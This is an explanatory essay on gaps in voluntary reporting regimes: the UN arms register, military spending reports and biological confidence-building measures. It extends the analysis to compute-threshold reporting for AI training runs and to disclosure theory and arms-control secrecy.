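# Voluntary reporting and national-security exemptions, from arms registers to AI training runs

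## What a reporting regime asks for and how its gaps are measured

The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms is a public record of the international weapons trade. Each year governments may report the tanks, warships, missiles and other major weapons they exported and imported. On 7 January 2026 President Trump directed US agencies to withdraw from the register and 65 other international bodies (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). Because reporting is voluntary, withdrawing did not violate any obligation to report.

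Similar arrangements exist for military spending, biological research and military emissions, and since 2023 some governments have tried to set them up for the developers of the largest AI models. All are reporting regimes, standing arrangements under which named parties send specified data to a named recipient at set times. To describe one, you need only say who reports, what they report, to whom, how often, and what happens if they don't. For the arms register, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) asks all UN member states to send it a report by 31 May on the previous calendar year's transfers in seven categories of major weapon, plus small arms. If a state doesn't report, the only consequence is a blank in the database. For the parallel report on military spending, due each 30 April, the General Assembly encourages states that send no data to explain why, according to UNODA's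 *Note Verbale MILEX Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026).

### Degrees of obligation

In a voluntary regime, states are asked to report and can decline. The General Assembly, for example, "calls upon" states to report to the arms register. In a politically binding regime, governments have promised one another to report without making the promise law. The commitments of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe are of this kind, and its states have exchanged yearly reports on arms imports and exports since 1998 (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022, *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers*). A legally binding regime rests on a treaty or statute. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, obliges its parties to report their arms exports and imports every year.

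A legal duty to report does not guarantee full reporting. Only 46 of the treaty's parties, about 40 per cent, reported fully in 2025, according to ABC Color's *La opacidad en la compraventa de armas aumenta* (2026). The duty also does not require publication. A party can file a restricted report, which only the secretariat and the other parties see.

According to *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, states had filed 63 reports on the previous year's transfers under the treaty by late August 2022 and 40 under the voluntary register, although the treaty bound only just over half of the UN's members. But 22 of the treaty reports were restricted, leaving 41 public, almost the same number as under the register. Even the higher total is weak evidence that legal obligation increases reporting, because states that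 choose to join such a treaty may be more willing to report anyway.

### Four measures of a gap

A missing report is the easiest gap to see, but it need not be the most important one. Four measures help to keep different kinds of gap apart:

- **Participation rate:** the share of the parties expected to report that send a report.
- **Coverage:** the share of the real quantity (weapons transferred, tonnes emitted, compute used) that the reports account for.
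- **Completeness:** how much of what a report is supposed to contain is actually there.
- **Accuracy:** whether what the report does contain is true.

In an invented example, a register covers five exporters. Exporter A sells 900 tanks a year to a single buyer, and B, C, D and E each sell 25 to a single buyer, so the total is 1,000. The form has boxes for number, buyer, model and year of manufacture. In 2001 only A reports, and it fills in the number and buyer truthfully but leaves the other two boxes blank. In 2002 A does not report. The other four fill in every box, but B and C each name the wrong buyer.

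| Measure | 2001: only A reports | 2002: B, C, D and E report |
|---|---|---|
| Participation rate | 1 of 5 exporters (20%) | 4 of 5 exporters (80%) |
| Coverage | 900 of 1,000 tanks (90%) | 100 of 1,000 tanks (10%) |
| Completeness | 2 of 4 boxes (50%) | 16 of 16 boxes (100%) |
| Accuracy | 2 of 2 entries (100%) | 14 of 16 entries (88%) |

On participation alone, 2002 looks four times as good. Anyone who wanted to know where the tanks went would prefer the record for 2001.

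The participation rate is also the easiest of the four to calculate, since it takes only a list of parties and a count of reports. Coverage requires an estimate of the true total from outside the regime. For arms, the usual source is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which keeps its own database of transfers. UNODA puts the register's coverage at around 90 per cent of the volume of the global arms trade, an estimate that rests on "relatively consistent reporting" by the largest exporters. UNIDIR cites a SIPRI figure that the top 20 exporters account for 98 per cent of the volume, and all of them have published export data through the register or the treaty at some point, though not necessarily every year. Holtom and colleagues found that half of the top 20 had reported to the register for at least 27 of its 30 years, which means the other half had missed more than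 three, so the 98 per cent is better read as an upper limit on coverage.

Coverage also depends on what the regime counts. A register could cover every transfer and still miss much of an arms build-up. For example, a country that builds tanks under a foreign licence acquires them without an "international transfer", so they fall outside the part of the register that states treat as standard. States can report weapons from national production as an extra, but only four did so in the 2022 round.

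Completeness varies even among the most regular reporters. Holtom and colleagues note that China and Russia give only the number of items in each category. Russia reported 12 combat aircraft delivered to Vietnam in 2021 without naming the type, whereas Belarus identified the four aircraft it sent to Serbia that year as MiG-29s. Spending reports also vary in detail because states can choose a standardized, simplified or single-figure form. A single figure counts as much toward the participation rate as a full breakdown.

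Accuracy is the hardest of the four to establish. The arms register offers a partial test, because the exporter and the importer should both report the same transfer. SIPRI (2015) compared 50 cases in which both countries had filed reports. The entries matched exactly in 5 cases and gave different numbers in 6, while in the other 39 only one side had listed the transfer. This is a poor result, but the test measures only agreement, so two matching entries can both be wrong, and a mismatch does not show which side erred.

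Some of the discrepancies come from estimates or mistakes by governments that had enough staff to report more accurately. The United Kingdom reported 8 Typhoon aircraft delivered to Saudi Arabia in 2014, while the manufacturer reported 11. The British figure was a yearly average derived from multi-year export licences, not a count of deliveries. The United States mistakenly listed 20 F-16s as delivered to Egypt in 2013, when other public reporting put the number at 8.

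### Nil returns

A blank in a register can mean that a state had nothing to report or that it chose not to answer. A nil return removes the ambiguity by stating that there is nothing to report. UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) asks for one from every government that neither imported nor exported weapons in the seven categories. A government that expects this to continue can file a "rolling" nil return, valid for three years. This saves paperwork, but the return stays accurate only if the state's plans do not change.

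Nil returns, in which states declare no transfers, raise participation but not coverage, so a fall in participation need not mean an equal fall in coverage. Holtom and colleagues report that nil returns made up 59 per cent of submissions to the arms register in 2000–2003 and 10 per cent for 2020. They also report totals for nearby years, with 124 submissions in 2001 and 41 in the database by September 2022 for transfers made in 2021. Applying the percentages to these totals suggests that roughly 73 states declared no transfers and 51 declared some in 2001, compared with about 4 and 37 for 2021. By this estimate, fewer nil returns account for about 69 of the 83 missing reports.

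So most of the fall in participation may have reduced the register's coverage only slightly. This is uncertain because a state that used to file nil returns and no longer reports could have started importing since, and the register would not show it.

### Training compute

For AI developers, the equivalent of weapons or tonnes is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. Chip speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second.

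A rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model from two numbers. One is the number of parameters, N, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, D, the words and word fragments in the training text, counted again each time the model passes over them. The approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as many, another 4. (In designs that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number in use.)

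Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Whether this counts as a large training run depends on the reporting threshold, the amount of training compute above which a duty applies. The run is well above the European Union's AI Act threshold of 10^25 FLOP but below the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked. To reach 10^26 with the same model, the developer would need slightly more than twice as much text.

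The reported number is likely to be less objective than the formula suggests, because developers and regulators have not settled what to count. Estimates usually include only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad body of text. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that this invites gaming and that developers should count all the compute used on a project, including discarded versions, except for work done only to reduce risks to society. Suppose the developer in the example trains three versions of its model and keeps the best. Counting only that version gives 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while counting all three gives 1.44 × 10^26, which puts the project over the higher threshold. Each figure is correct under its own counting rule, as were the counts of 8 and 11 Typhoons.

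Casper and colleagues describe a real case in which the choice of rule mattered. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, but that figure excluded the cost of training R1, a stronger model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3.

### Why regulators use compute

The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, once it has chosen N and D. A regulator can therefore ask for the estimate at a stage when nobody can test the model's abilities. Outsiders can also check the figure afterwards, at least in principle. Because runs of this size cost millions of dollars, universities and small companies fall below a high threshold.

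The other reason is that compute correlates with capability. As training compute rises, along with parameters and data, a model's average prediction error falls fairly smoothly and predictably. The abilities that result are less predictable. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues in response that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

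Compute thresholds have more serious weaknesses. The same article cites research in which better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that pace, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP would need only a quarter as much 18 months later, and a fixed threshold of 10^26 would no longer catch it. Refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some match an increase of more than twentyfold. Specialised biology models can be dangerous with a tiny fraction of the compute of a large language model. The article concludes that a threshold should be used to select models for closer examination, which seems right. Even a perfect record of large training runs would miss some of the risk.

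### From arms to training runs

All four measures also apply to AI. The participation rate becomes the share of developers with a large training run that report it, and coverage becomes the share of the compute used in such runs that the reports account for. Completeness and accuracy keep their meanings. One difference is that a reporting duty that starts at a threshold has, in its simplest form, no nil return. When a developer files nothing, the regulator therefore can't tell whether it is below the threshold or is above it and ignoring the rule.

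Whether gaps in military reporting predict gaps in AI reporting depends partly on why states don't report. Small states with few officials and nothing to declare have no close counterpart among companies that can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but secrecy could also keep AI developers from reporting. Many regimes contain a national-security exemption, a rule that, on grounds of defence or security, lets a party withhold data or leaves an activity outside the regime. If such a rule removed one very large developer from the record, the result would resemble the invented register in 2002, when participation was high but most of the tanks went unreported.

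## How many states report military data, and how much the reports cover

In 2024 about a third of UN member states reported to the arms register, and slightly fewer reported their military spending. Participation was higher in the Biological Weapons Convention, where about 60 per cent of parties submitted yearly reports on their laboratories and biological defence programmes. The arms and spending counts in the table come from UNODA's yearbook, and the biological counts come from *Championing disarmament*, a chapter of the UN Secretary-General's annual report for 2025.

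| Regime | Expected to report | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Register of Conventional Arms | 193 UN members | 74 (38%) | 65 (34%) |
| UN Report on Military Expenditures | 193 UN members | 63 (33%) | 57 (30%) |
| Biological confidence-building measures | about 185 treaty parties | 105 (about 57%) | 113 (about 60%) |

These rates give Tuvalu the same weight as the United States, so coverage can be very different.

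### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The General Assembly created the register in December 1991 to promote openness about armaments. According to UNODA, openness reduces misunderstanding between governments, and the data can give early warning of trouble. The seven categories of major weapon are battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. Armed drones count as aircraft or helicopters. Governments send their figures to UNODA through an online form or by email, and UNODA publishes them in a database that goes back to 1992.

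UNODA counts 175 states that have reported at least once, which leaves 18 UN members that never have. Many states have since stopped or report irregularly. In 2001, 124 states reported, about two-thirds of the UN's members at the time. By 2024 the share had fallen to about one-third, and more than 100 states that had reported in other years sent nothing.

UNODA has given three different totals for 2024: 65 in the overview of its yearbook, 69 in the fuller account of the register in the same chapter, and 71 in a note to governments of February 2026. The most likely reason is late reports, which the online database adds automatically, so the total depends on the date of the count. The size of the fall from 2023 depends on which figures are used. A fall from 74 to 65 is 12 per cent, while the yearbook's regional figures, which add up to 75 for 2023 and 69 for 2024, imply a fall of 8 per cent.

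According to UNODA's note, 75 members, or 39 per cent, reported for 2025, returning participation to its 2023 level. Governments had until 31 May 2026 to report for the next round, the first since President Trump ordered the US withdrawal.

Whether participation appears to be falling or recovering depends on which years are compared. In the yearbook's overview, UNODA finds a slight decline from 2023 to 2024, but further on it finds an increase in 2022–2024 over the previous three years. A 2025 General Assembly resolution can therefore welcome rising participation while the yearbook's overview reports a fall. Neither comparison goes back to 2001, when participation was almost twice as high.

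UNODA attributes part of the recent increase to an arrangement with the secretariat of the Arms Trade Treaty. A government that files its yearly treaty report can tick a box to share it with UNODA, which can then count it as a submission to the register. This saves officials from writing the same report twice, but some of the added submissions contain only information that governments had already given to the treaty secretariat.

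Participation varies widely by region. The UN's 54 African members sent 8 reports in 2024. The Western European and other states group, which has about 29 members counting the United States, sent 26. Four of the five regional groups sent fewer reports than in 2023, and Africa sent one more.

### The UN Report on Military Expenditures

The General Assembly set up the spending report in 1980, eleven years before the register. UNODA collects the forms and publishes them online and in a report of the Secretary-General. The standardized and simplified forms break spending down by branch of the armed forces and by function. The single-figure form came later, and a group of government experts recommended it in 2017.

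States submitted 57 reports in 2024, down from 63 the year before according to the yearbook's overview, or 64 according to its detailed account. No African state reported in 2024, and only one did in 2023. Latin American and Caribbean states sent 9 reports, down from 13. The number from Western European and other states stayed at 21. In April 2024, UNODA and SIPRI held online training in how to prepare the reports, which more than 60 government representatives attended.

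Coverage could be much higher or much lower than 30 per cent. UNODA cites SIPRI's estimate that the world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2024, with the United States, China, Russia, Germany and India accounting for 60 per cent. Reports from those five states alone would cover 60 per cent of world military spending with a participation rate under 3 per cent, while reports from all the other states would cover 40 per cent with a participation rate of 97 per cent.

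A missing spending report is also weaker evidence of secrecy than it might seem. A SIPRI guide explains how officials can fill in the UN form from their country's public budget. When that budget is detailed, the form mainly rearranges published figures so that they are easier to compare.

### The biological confidence-building measures

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, but it has no system for verifying compliance. As a partial substitute, the parties agreed in 1986 to exchange annual reports known as confidence-building measures. The reporting forms have changed little since their early versions, according to *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024). They cover research centres and laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, scientific publications,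 national laws, past offensive weapons programmes and vaccine factories. A government can in effect file a nil return on any of these subjects by marking "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for that form on a cover page.

The reports go to the convention's Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, which distributes them to all the parties. The 1986 agreement described the measures as "politically binding", and governments still disagree about whether that requires them to report or only encourages it.

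In 1987, the first year, 17 states reported, roughly 16 per cent of the treaty's parties, which then numbered a little over 100. Shearer and colleagues note that the rate first passed one-half in 2021 and that the number of reports first passed 100 in 2023. (They count 104 for that year, while the UN counts 105.) States submitted a record 113 reports in 2024, while participation in both the arms register and the spending report fell.

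The increase has helped people outside government less. According to UNODA's *CBM statistics* (2024), the official portal makes a report public only if the government that wrote it consents. Of the 104 reports that Shearer and colleagues counted for 2023, 31 were public. An outside researcher could read reports from about 17 per cent of the treaty's parties, less than half the share of UN members whose reports to the arms register were available that year.

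### How a third of states can cover most of the arms trade

UNODA estimates that the register covers about 90 per cent of the arms trade, although its participation rate is only 34 to 39 per cent. Coverage can be this much higher than participation because most states export few weapons or none. SIPRI identified only 66 suppliers of major arms in 2021–25. The 25 largest accounted for 98 per cent of exports and the 5 largest for 70 per cent.

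Defaiya's *SIPRI* (2026), a trade-press summary of the institute's data, gives the ten largest arms exporters' shares of world exports. They were the United States (42 per cent), France (9.8), Russia (6.8), Germany (5.7), China (5.6), Italy (5.1), Israel (4.4), the United Kingdom (3.4), South Korea (3.0) and Spain (2.3). Together these ten made up 88 per cent. The next table uses these shares and assumes that the named exporters report everything and other states report nothing.

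| Who reports | Participation rate | Coverage of exports |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 0.5% | 42% |
| The 5 largest exporters | 3% | 70% |
| The 10 largest exporters | 5% | 88% |
| The 25 largest exporters | 13% | 98% |
| All 66 exporters | 34% | 100% |

Ten reports would be enough to come close to UNODA's 90 per cent. This is why regular reporting by the largest exporters matters so much more than the total number of reports. Of the 69 reports that UNODA counted for 2024, only 35 contained any exports of major weapons, so about half of the participants added nothing to coverage on the export side. (They may still have reported imports or small arms.)

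The regional pattern of reporting also raises coverage. Seven of the ten largest exporters belong to the Western European and other group, where nearly every state reports, and those seven accounted for about 73 per cent of world exports. Reports from Asia and the Pacific fell from 9 to 7 in 2024, but this would have reduced coverage noticeably only if China or South Korea had stopped reporting.

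The 90 per cent figure is plausible for a year in which all the biggest exporters report. If even one of them were missing, coverage could fall below that level, since France's share alone is almost 10 per cent. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025) lists France among the states that had not filed their Arms Trade Treaty report on 2024 transfers by 5 October 2025, four months after the deadline, and its report for the previous year had also been overdue. If France was equally late with the register, coverage would have been lower until its report arrived.

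The comparison is also inexact. SIPRI measures volume by the military value of the weapons, not by price or number, and its definition of major arms does not exactly match the register's seven categories. The estimate could easily be wrong by several percentage points, but coverage would fall to the participation rate only if the United States or several of the other large exporters were missing.

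The same calculation is hardly possible for the biological reports, because it would need a total number of relevant laboratories, and it is unclear which laboratories should count. Several experts whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed pointed out that dangerous research does not always require a laboratory at biosafety level 4, the strictest level of containment. Much of it can take place at levels 2 and 3, and the forms may not cover those laboratories. A country with a large research sector could find it prohibitively difficult to report all of them.

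### What the US withdrawal removes

The memorandum of 7 January 2026 directs US agencies to withdraw from the listed organizations "as soon as possible". For UN entities, the Federal Register text defines withdrawal as stopping participation or funding, as far as the law permits. The arms register has no membership, so a government takes part in it mainly by sending a report.

If the United States stops reporting and nothing else changes, the number of reports falls from the 75 of 2025 to 74. The participation rate drops from 38.9 to 38.3 per cent, a smaller change than the disagreement among UNODA's own counts for 2024. The effect on coverage is of another order:

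coverage without US reports ≈ 90% − 42% = 48%

This assumes that the 90 per cent includes all US exports, which is generous, given that the United States has made mistakes in its reports before. The 42 per cent is a five-year average, so any single year may differ. But the result does not depend much on either assumption, because even if every other exporter reported in full, coverage could not exceed 58 per cent.

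The loss would have been smaller a few years ago. The United States increased its arms exports by 27 per cent between 2016–20 and 2021–25, and its share of the world total rose from 36 to 42 per cent (SIPRI 2026). The larger a supplier's share, the more the record depends on that supplier's willingness to report.

Importers could restore part of the missing data, because a country that buys American aircraft can report them as imports. If importers reported a share *s* of US exports, coverage would be:

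coverage ≈ 48% + (42% × *s*)

If importers reported half of US exports, coverage would recover to 69 per cent. Reaching even half would be difficult because imports are much less concentrated than exports. Ukraine, the largest importer in 2021–25, took only 9.7 per cent of the world total. Many buyers would have to report to replace the single US report, and only 32 states reported imports of major weapons in 2024. SIPRI's earlier comparison of exporters' and importers' reports is also discouraging, because usually only one of the two governments had listed the transfer.

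Other governments would then lose an official figure for American arms sales that they can cite to the United States as its own account, and researchers would lose a figure they can use to check their estimates. The sales would not become secret, because SIPRI can still estimate them for its own database.

The memorandum also lists the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty under which countries report their greenhouse gas emissions. Leaving it would end a legal duty to report, whereas reporting to the arms register is voluntary. The list does not include the Biological Weapons Convention or the UN Report on Military Expenditures. The United States can therefore stop reporting its arms exports and continue to report its military spending.

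### Partial reports

A state counts as a participant in the arms register however little it reports, and most participants leave out the optional parts. Of the 69 reports for 2024, 15 included the weapons a country already held, and 5 included weapons it had bought from its own manufacturers. Without the figures on existing weapons, a neighbour can see that a country imported 50 tanks but not whether it already had 100 or 2,000.

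Small arms are a partial exception. They also fall outside the original seven categories, but 56 states reported them in 2024, well above the number that reported exports or imports of major weapons.

Spending reports are better in this respect. Of the 57 for 2024, 26 used the simplified form and 23 the standardized one, so 86 per cent gave a breakdown. Another 4 gave a single figure, and the remaining 4 were nil returns. The spending regime has the lowest participation rate of the three, but the states that take part send fairly detailed reports. They may still leave boxes empty on a form with a breakdown, so the type of form gives only a rough idea of completeness.

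The biological reports can be incomplete by design. Governments do not have to fill in every form, and at the treaty's 2022 review conference Japan led a proposal that newcomers should start with a single form and add others in later years. Supporters argue that some data are better than none and that the first report takes by far the most work. This seems a sensible way to bring states in, but it would raise the participation rate faster than the amount of information.

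### Errors and omissions

An arms transfer involves a second government that could notice a mistake in the first one's report, and SIPRI's comparison relied on this. Readers can check a report on military spending against the state's published budget, if there is one. A laboratory usually has no counterpart abroad that reports on the same work, so an error or a lie in a biological report is harder to find.

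A declaration can go uncorrected even when a problem with it is known. Rappert and Gould's *Biological Weapons Convention* (2014) examined South Africa's declaration about its past biological weapons programme. The apartheid government had run a chemical and biological warfare programme, and the country had not revised its declaration. Governments write their own declarations, and the convention has no formal review that would make them revisit old ones.

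Shearer and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how much people who work with the biological reports trust them. Between May 2023 and January 2024, they interviewed 53 experts in 37 sessions. Of these experts, 38 worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent. Interviewees commonly worried about inaccurate or missing information, and several thought that governments share only what they want to. Interviewees also thought governments were unlikely to report anything incriminating, or anything not already available by other means. If they are right, the reports may reassure countries about neighbours that are obeying the treaty but will seldom expose violations.

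Some errors are unintentional. Governments differ on what counts as biological defence, translations of key terms vary, and some countries lack the staff to find all the relevant laboratories or check their entries before submitting them. But an honest error and a concealed programme can look the same in a report, and the convention has no formal process for reviewing reports, questioning governments about discrepancies and resolving other parties' suspicions.

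These findings are opinions, and the study did not check any report against the facts. The sample also leans towards governments that take part. Of the 23 interviews with delegations, 17 were with countries that report regularly, and 11 states that the researchers approached declined. Because one might expect regular participants to defend the system, their doubts are more persuasive. But interviews cannot provide an error rate, and it remains unknown whether a few reports are badly wrong or most are slightly wrong.

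The interviewees also questioned whether an accurate report would be informative. The forms cover such things as laboratory space and staff numbers because they date from a time when a weapons programme needed large facilities. These figures reveal less now that researchers can do at small scale what once required producing pathogens in bulk. Outbreak news and scientific papers also now appear in online databases sooner than they could in a yearly form.

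Revising the forms is politically difficult. In 2022 Russia proposed that countries also report military biological work outside their own territory. Several interviewees thought the proposal was politically motivated and feared it would cast suspicion on legitimate cooperation with poorer countries. One wanted the information in principle but thought the risk that it would be used for disinformation was too great.

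Most of those interviewed still saw some value in reporting. Many delegations said that gathering the data had helped them understand their own country's laboratories, find the right contacts and notice gaps in national rules. A government gets these benefits even if no other government reads its report. According to *Strengthening Trust in Bioscience Research & Development*, by NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, many people in the field consider the reports necessary but insufficient, and there is no consensus that traditional verification would be practical.

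Shearer and colleagues could not establish whether, or how much, other states use the data in the reports, and the convention has no formal capacity to compile or summarize them. In 2023 the Implementation Support Unit announced automatic translation and better search for the online platform. This should make the reports easier to read, but governments with many other demands on their staff still have to do the analysis.

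## Why some parties report and others stay silent

A well-known result in economics implies that nearly every party should report to a voluntary register. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) analyze sellers who know how good their products are and can prove it. If proof costs nothing and nobody can fake it, every seller except the one with the worst product will disclose, because buyers take silence as bad news.

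More than 100 governments that had reported to the arms register in other years sent nothing in 2024, although by the same logic any government with a reasonably reassuring record should publish it. So at least one of the assumptions behind that logic must be false for arms, and the remedy depends on which one.

### How silence unravels

In a simple model of reporting, each state has a quality between 0 and 1, which measures how reassuring its record would look to its neighbours if they could read it. States are spread evenly over this range. Neighbours value a reporting state at its true quality and a silent state at the average quality of all silent states.

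If nobody reports, neighbours value every state at the average quality, 0.5. States above 0.5 then gain by reporting, which lowers the average of the rest to 0.25. Now states between 0.25 and 0.5 gain by reporting, which lowers the average to 0.125. This continues until only a state with quality 0 has no reason to report.

UNODA's *Transparency in armaments* similarly describes voluntary reporting as a sign of "domestic confidence", meaning that a government is ready for the media and academics to scrutinize its defence policies. By this reasoning, silence should raise doubts about whether a government is ready for that scrutiny.

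Two later papers explain why the process can stop early. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) assumes that disclosing can itself harm a party, for example by giving useful information to a competitor. Silence then has an innocent explanation, so readers judge it less harshly. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows that some parties can stay silent even when disclosing does no such harm, if readers are unsure whether those parties have the data.

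### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real register. Suppose that reporting costs 0.1, in the same units as quality. Let *t* be the quality at which a state is indifferent between reporting and silence. If all the states from 0 to *t* are silent, their average is *t*/2, so:

t − 0.1 = t/2, which gives t = 0.2

The lowest 20 per cent of states stay silent and the other 80 per cent report.

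Now suppose that the top fifth, the states with qualities from 0.8 to 1, have sensitive data, and that reporting costs them 0.6. Their average quality is 0.9. If they all stay silent, along with the states from 0 to *t*, the average quality of the silent states is:

(t × t/2 + 0.2 × 0.9) / (t + 0.2)

A state at *t* still pays only 0.1 to report, so it is indifferent when:

t − 0.1 = (t²/2 + 0.18) / (t + 0.2)

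Multiplying out gives t² + 0.2t − 0.4 = 0, so t ≈ 0.54. The lowest 54 per cent and the top 20 per cent of states now stay silent, 74 per cent in all. Neighbours value these silent states at about 0.44. Even a state with a perfect record would keep only 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 by reporting, so the top fifth do better by staying silent.

States between 0.2 and 0.54 have stopped reporting, even though reporting is no more burdensome for them than before. They make up 34 per cent of all states, more than the top fifth, whose secrets started the change. Some silent states now have excellent records, so neighbours view silence more favourably, and states with mediocre records can hide by staying silent too.

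With these costs, the original outcome is also possible. If neighbours expect the top fifth to report, they value a silent state at only 0.1. A state with quality 0.8 then prefers to report, since reporting leaves it with 0.2 after the cost is subtracted. Either pattern can last once everyone expects it, so a register could lose most of its reports through a change in expectations alone. The outcome with more silent states becomes the only possible one when the cost to the top fifth exceeds 0.7.

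Doubt about whether a state has the data works in a similar way. Set the cost back to zero and suppose that a quarter of states, spread evenly over all qualities, have no records from which to report. Neighbours cannot tell them apart from states that are hiding something. Among the states that do have data, those below *t* stay silent, where *t* equals the average of all the silent states:

t = (1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × t × t/2) / (1/4 + 3/4 × t)

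This simplifies to 3t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = 1/3. Half of all states are silent, and half of those are silent by choice.

In these models, reports are always true, but nobody systematically checks reports to the UN registers. The modelled states also report everything or nothing, while a real government can send a form with most of the detail missing. The models' single scale of quality is too simple as well, because a large arsenal may reassure an ally and alarm a neighbour.

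Perhaps the models' most important omission is the possibility that nobody notices when a state fails to report. They assume that someone always notices and thinks less of the state, but a state that expects no one to notice loses nothing by staying silent, whatever its record. Shearer and colleagues could not establish how much governments use the biological reports at all.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

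The example's value of 0.6 for the harm from openness was arbitrary, but a large value is realistic in military affairs. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse to let in enough inspectors to prove their compliance, because the same access could help a rival attack them. Without that access, each side can fear that the other will cheat. This helps explain why rivals pursue expensive arms races when they could usually reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to limit their weapons.

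In their model, one state could secretly arm and another watches it. The probability that the watcher detects a secret attempt rises with openness. An agreement has to satisfy two requirements. First, detection must be likely enough to make cheating unprofitable:

chance of being caught × benefits of the agreement ≥ expected gain from arming − cost of arming

An arms agreement must be open enough for each side to detect cheating, but not so open that either side learns enough to prefer attacking, or building up its own forces, to keeping the agreement. If detecting cheating requires more openness than this limit allows, no agreement is possible. Suppose a rival needs a 70 per cent chance of detecting cheating, but any inspections that give it more than a 50 per cent chance would also expose the other side's air defences. The two governments might then fail to reach a deal even if both sincerely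 wanted one.

Coe and Vaynman show that if openness revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The difficulty comes entirely from what else an inspector might see. It should be worse when the weapons are small, quick to produce or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors then have to look more closely and in more places. It should also be worse where the government controls the press and the army runs the relevant sites, because an inspector would learn more there that was not already public than in a state with a free press and civilian-owned factories.

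Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of openness and note that readers may infer more from them than a government meant to reveal. For example, a list of missile deliveries might help a rival estimate how long a country's stocks would last in a war.

Their most striking case is Iraq. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction and had no such weapons, though it planned to resume the programmes after sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the presidential palaces were big enough to hide weapons work. Inspecting either would have revealed how he protected himself, at a time when the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

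Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discussed whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly read the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, as the disclosure theory predicts. In this case the inference was wrong, and it contributed to the 2003 invasion.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces because it would have revealed that stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and the government feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise to help against a German attack. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count, but they reached no such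 agreement on armies or air forces.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union also reached agreements when compliance could be checked less intrusively. They failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but later reached the first SALT agreement, when they could check compliance by satellite, without inspectors. Mobile intermediate-range missiles were harder to see from space. The 1987 treaty banning them became possible after the United States narrowed its demand for "anytime, anywhere" inspections and devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

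Soviet leaders had also come to think that their military resisted inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence. Outsiders would have had trouble distinguishing this motive from a real security concern, because the military would have said that inspection was dangerous in either case.

These cases show that a government can have good reasons for secrecy even if it is not breaking any rule. The evidence from Iraq is especially strong because it includes what officials said in private. But Coe and Vaynman studied agreements to limit weapons, most of them between rivals and many requiring inspectors on military sites. A yearly form reveals far less than an inspection, so the trade-off should be milder for a register and can't be assumed to explain the missing reports.

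### Open and closed states

If secrecy does explain them, states that already publish a lot about their armed forces should report, because the form adds little to what a rival can read elsewhere. Closed states should stay silent. The arms register partly fits this prediction. In a report published by the United Nations (2016), a group of government experts found that 18 of 30 Western European and other states, and 16 of 23 Eastern European ones, reported even in 2012, the register's worst year up to then. In the Middle East, only Lebanon and Qatar reported at any time from 2012 to 2015. (This count leaves out Israel, which belongs to the Western group at the UN.)

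The silence in the Middle East is awkward because concern about that region was the original reason for the register. SIPRI noted in 2015 that many countries that had imported large numbers of major weapons the year before had not reported. Governments with hostile neighbours have obvious reasons to keep large arms purchases secret, but many of these purchases were already public. SIPRI could identify the missing importers partly because exporters had reported the sales. Arab governments have also long objected that the register leaves out weapons of mass destruction, with Israel's nuclear weapons particularly in mind, so some of their silence may be a protest.

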